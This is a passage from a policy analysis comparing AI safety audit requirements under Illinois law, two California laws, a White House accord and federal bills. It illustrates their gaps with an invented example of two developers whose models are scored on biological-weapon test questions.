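- the lead auditor's signature.

Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or declare it safe.

Section 10 also brings the auditor closer to assessing danger, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. To check this properly, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public statements with its private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. The act doesn't specify how thorough this comparison must be.

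Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor no right to object to a redaction or to tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the missing material, which METR was able to do in November.

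Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater threat. Illinois is better placed than New York City to use publicity to enforce its law. From 2027 large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have, so outsiders will know whose audits to look for.

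### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose two invented developers, Tern and Plover, both test their models with 50 questions about making biological weapons, and most experts think a model becomes dangerous at about 25 correct answers. Tern's framework forbids the release of a model that answers 45 or more correctly. Plover's framework sets the limit at 25 and also promises an outside test before every release.

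| | Tern | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the framework | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| New model's score | 41 | 20 |
| Departure from its own framework | None | Released the model before the outside test was finished |
| Auditor's likely finding | Substantial compliance | A material deviation |
| Possible penalty | None | Up to $1 million |

Tern's auditor would accurately report that the company had a framework covering all ten subjects, that staff ran the test before release, and that the head of safety had the power to stop the release. The auditor would not have to say that a limit of 45 is far too high, because the act calls for recommendations on compliance, not on better limits. The act does not forbid adding that criticism, but the auditor might hold back because Tern will choose next year's auditor.

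The public would learn the limit from Tern's framework and, from its release summary, that the new model scored below it. The exact score might stay secret, since the act requires only a summary of results and Tern could say that details would help terrorists. Experts could still read the framework and object to the limit. But a customer who saw only that an independent auditor had found Tern in compliance with Illinois's AI safety law, and Plover in breach of it, would choose Tern's model, which is the more dangerous of the two.

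This kind of audit gives developers a reason to promise little. The act limits this problem by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so Plover couldn't quietly raise its limit to 45. The rule against misleading statements would also apply if Tern advertised that its model posed no biological risk.

### California's two laws

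A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks. An earlier version would also have made them hire auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Several other bills, including one on companion chatbots, also lost their audit provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from 1 July, found that the state had still not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, and the two September laws are an attempt to set such rules.

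AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition may leave out purely voluntary work, such as ORCAA's audit of HireVue.

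To register, an auditor submits its contact details, qualifications, procedures and a description of its services, and the agency publishes them. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require passing an examination. The agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it, but auditors must show their registration number in their advertisements, and some customers will probably take the number for official approval.

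The rules of conduct are more substantial. Auditors may not review their own work, which would be a problem for a firm like AIUC that helps clients build the safeguards it later tests. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the past 12 months and had material responsibility for the matter under review. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law allows someone to join the company immediately after signing a favourable report.

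Under AB 1405, the report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. That rule would have required a disclosure like METR's about the check that Anthropic dropped. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards, as long as their reports address the required subjects.

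SB 813 adds a higher tier, the "independent verification organization". The agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. They propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. Each year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but not on what their audits found. The law explicitly makes hiring one voluntary.

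### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems under licence from the attorney general. The plan gave developers a strong legal reason to seek a certificate, which would matter if, for example, a certified chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug and the injured patient sued the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the successive versions of the bill.

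| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | The patient's position |
|---|---|---|
| First version on AI | Affirmative defence | Loses if the developer proves it had a certificate at the time of the injury |
| Second version | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Must prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate |
| Final law | Relevant, but not conclusive | The court weighs the audit with the other evidence |

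Under the first version, a private certifier's decision could have ended the case, even if the patient had emails showing that the developer knew about the fault. The second version had a presumption like the one Colorado enacted and then abandoned, and those emails might have been enough for the patient to win. A later version dropped the presumption, and committee amendments in July added the present rule.

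The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about assessments that mainly protect companies applies well to the first version. If a developer could choose a lenient certifier, it would have bought immunity from claims by the people its product injured. The final rule removes that danger. It can even help the patient, who may use an audit that listed the dosing problem if the developer can't keep it confidential.

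But the final law leaves developers with little reason to hire a verification organisation. They don't have to hire one and can't count on legal protection if they do, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers, or developers who expect a good audit to impress a jury. The state could have kept a reward only for audits that test the product for the kind of harm at issue, but that would have required standards that don't yet exist.

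### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

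Each company is to set up internal controls and a team to run them, bring in an outside assessor, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The assessor, who may be an auditor or an "evaluator", checks whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). Tern's control would pass, since it works as intended whenever it stops a model that scores 45.

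Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could satisfy it by having a consultant spend a week reading its procedures or by giving a specialist team months of access to its models. Desai's firm would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she describes the gap accurately.

In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards they are supposed to apply are finished. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts, though an auditor who helps to write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.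 The commitments remain voluntary and include no date for finishing an audit.

The accord does leave room for binding rules, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Federal bills

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed a stricter scheme in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules.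 Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records.

| | Illinois | California | White House accord | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Not under these two laws | They have promised one | Yes, twice a year |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the act and its own framework? | Are there adequate controls for complying with state law? | Do the company's controls work as intended? | Did the developer comply, and is its framework adequate? |
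| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Undefined | Licensed organisations |
| Who receives the result | The public and the state, after redaction | The client | A committee of the company's board | A federal agency |

The federal draft is the only one of the four that would catch Tern, because it would require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate. Adequacy is more useful to assess than whether Tern followed the framework, but harder to judge consistently. Two competent auditors who examined Tern's records should agree that it ran its test before release. They might disagree about whether the limit should be 25 or 30, and Tern would have good reason to hire the one who preferred 30. If a federal agency licensed auditors without publishing limits, it would leave the choice of limit to the auditors.

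In June, Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators give their own view of each major risk and say publicly whether they disagree with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions are appropriate. It also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block the release of those that fail. These proposals go further than the Illinois act, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supported.

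### Whether enough auditors exist

Business groups opposing AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, said the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". They argued that companies need certified professionals who are accountable for misconduct and follow clear standards. Supporters of the bills, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, largely agree about the shortage but see it as a reason for the state to start building a profession. The shortage will continue, and audits won't be required, if lawmakers wait until there are auditors and auditors don't train until they have clients.

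California is organising the supply of auditors first, while Illinois is creating demand for audits. Their timetables don't fit together well, because Illinois's first audits can begin on the day that California's criteria for verification organisations are due, a year before California's register has to open.

The shortage of specialists may be manageable for audits of frontier developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Ten audits of that size would need about five person-years, a small share of what the world's few hundred specialists could supply. Audits that covered every catastrophic risk would take longer, and ties to the developers would disqualify some specialists, but the work still seems feasible. It would be much less so if lawmakers required the same depth for every hiring tool and chatbot.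 The Illinois law reduces the need for specialists further because its audits mainly check compliance, which accountants can do with a few technical advisers. The risk is that accounting firms come to dominate the market and audits stay procedural because the auditors lack the skills to do more.

### Standards, capture and cost

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants' standards cover planning an audit, collecting evidence and reporting findings, but don't specify how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal law. It argues that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and that third-party audits are among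 the requirements that depend on those prerequisites.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody could yet know the right standards, and that the way to learn was to build a trial system and see what happened. This approach is reasonable if lawmakers treat the first audits as a trial and revise the rules. Illinois has partly provided for this by requiring its emergency management agency to recommend any needed changes to the act every year from 2029.

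An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding safety standard. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the commission because it could update technical rules faster than a legislature can. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the standards. Instead, working groups will advise the agency, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. Including competitors may help a little, because one company's engineers can object to a rule that suits only another's product, but they may all prefer weak rules. The agency can reduce this risk by also inviting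 consumer and labour groups, which the law permits but doesn't require.

The cost to the states is modest. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register, and auditors' fees are supposed to cover the cost of the final version. Illinois charges its administrative costs to the large developers. The companies' own costs are harder to estimate, but Illinois's revenue threshold protects small firms from them. California has no such threshold for auditors, so a small specialist firm will have to register and keep records for ten years, as a large accounting firm will. Some small firms may decide the work isn't worth it.

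### Different rules in different states

TechNet also objects that each state is inventing its own system. It cites a proposal for verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and fears that developers will face "best practices" that are technically incompatible. For now this is mostly a prediction, because California requires no audit under these laws and a developer could follow its own framework in every state at once. California's agency must also, as far as practicable, let auditors reuse work from similar requirements elsewhere. The objection would be stronger if two states set different limits on what a model may do.

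To avoid duplication, Illinois lets its emergency management agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state act, provided that the federal requirements on both incident reports and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House accord couldn't qualify, because it is voluntary. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill dated 22 July, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than Illinois does in at least two respects. It would count any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), whereas Illinois counts these events only if someone dies or is injured. That would help the bill meet the condition on incidents, but Illinois would still have to compare the audits. If Congress passed a law with weaker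 audit requirements, developers would need both the federal and the Illinois audits, unless Congress also overrode the state's law.
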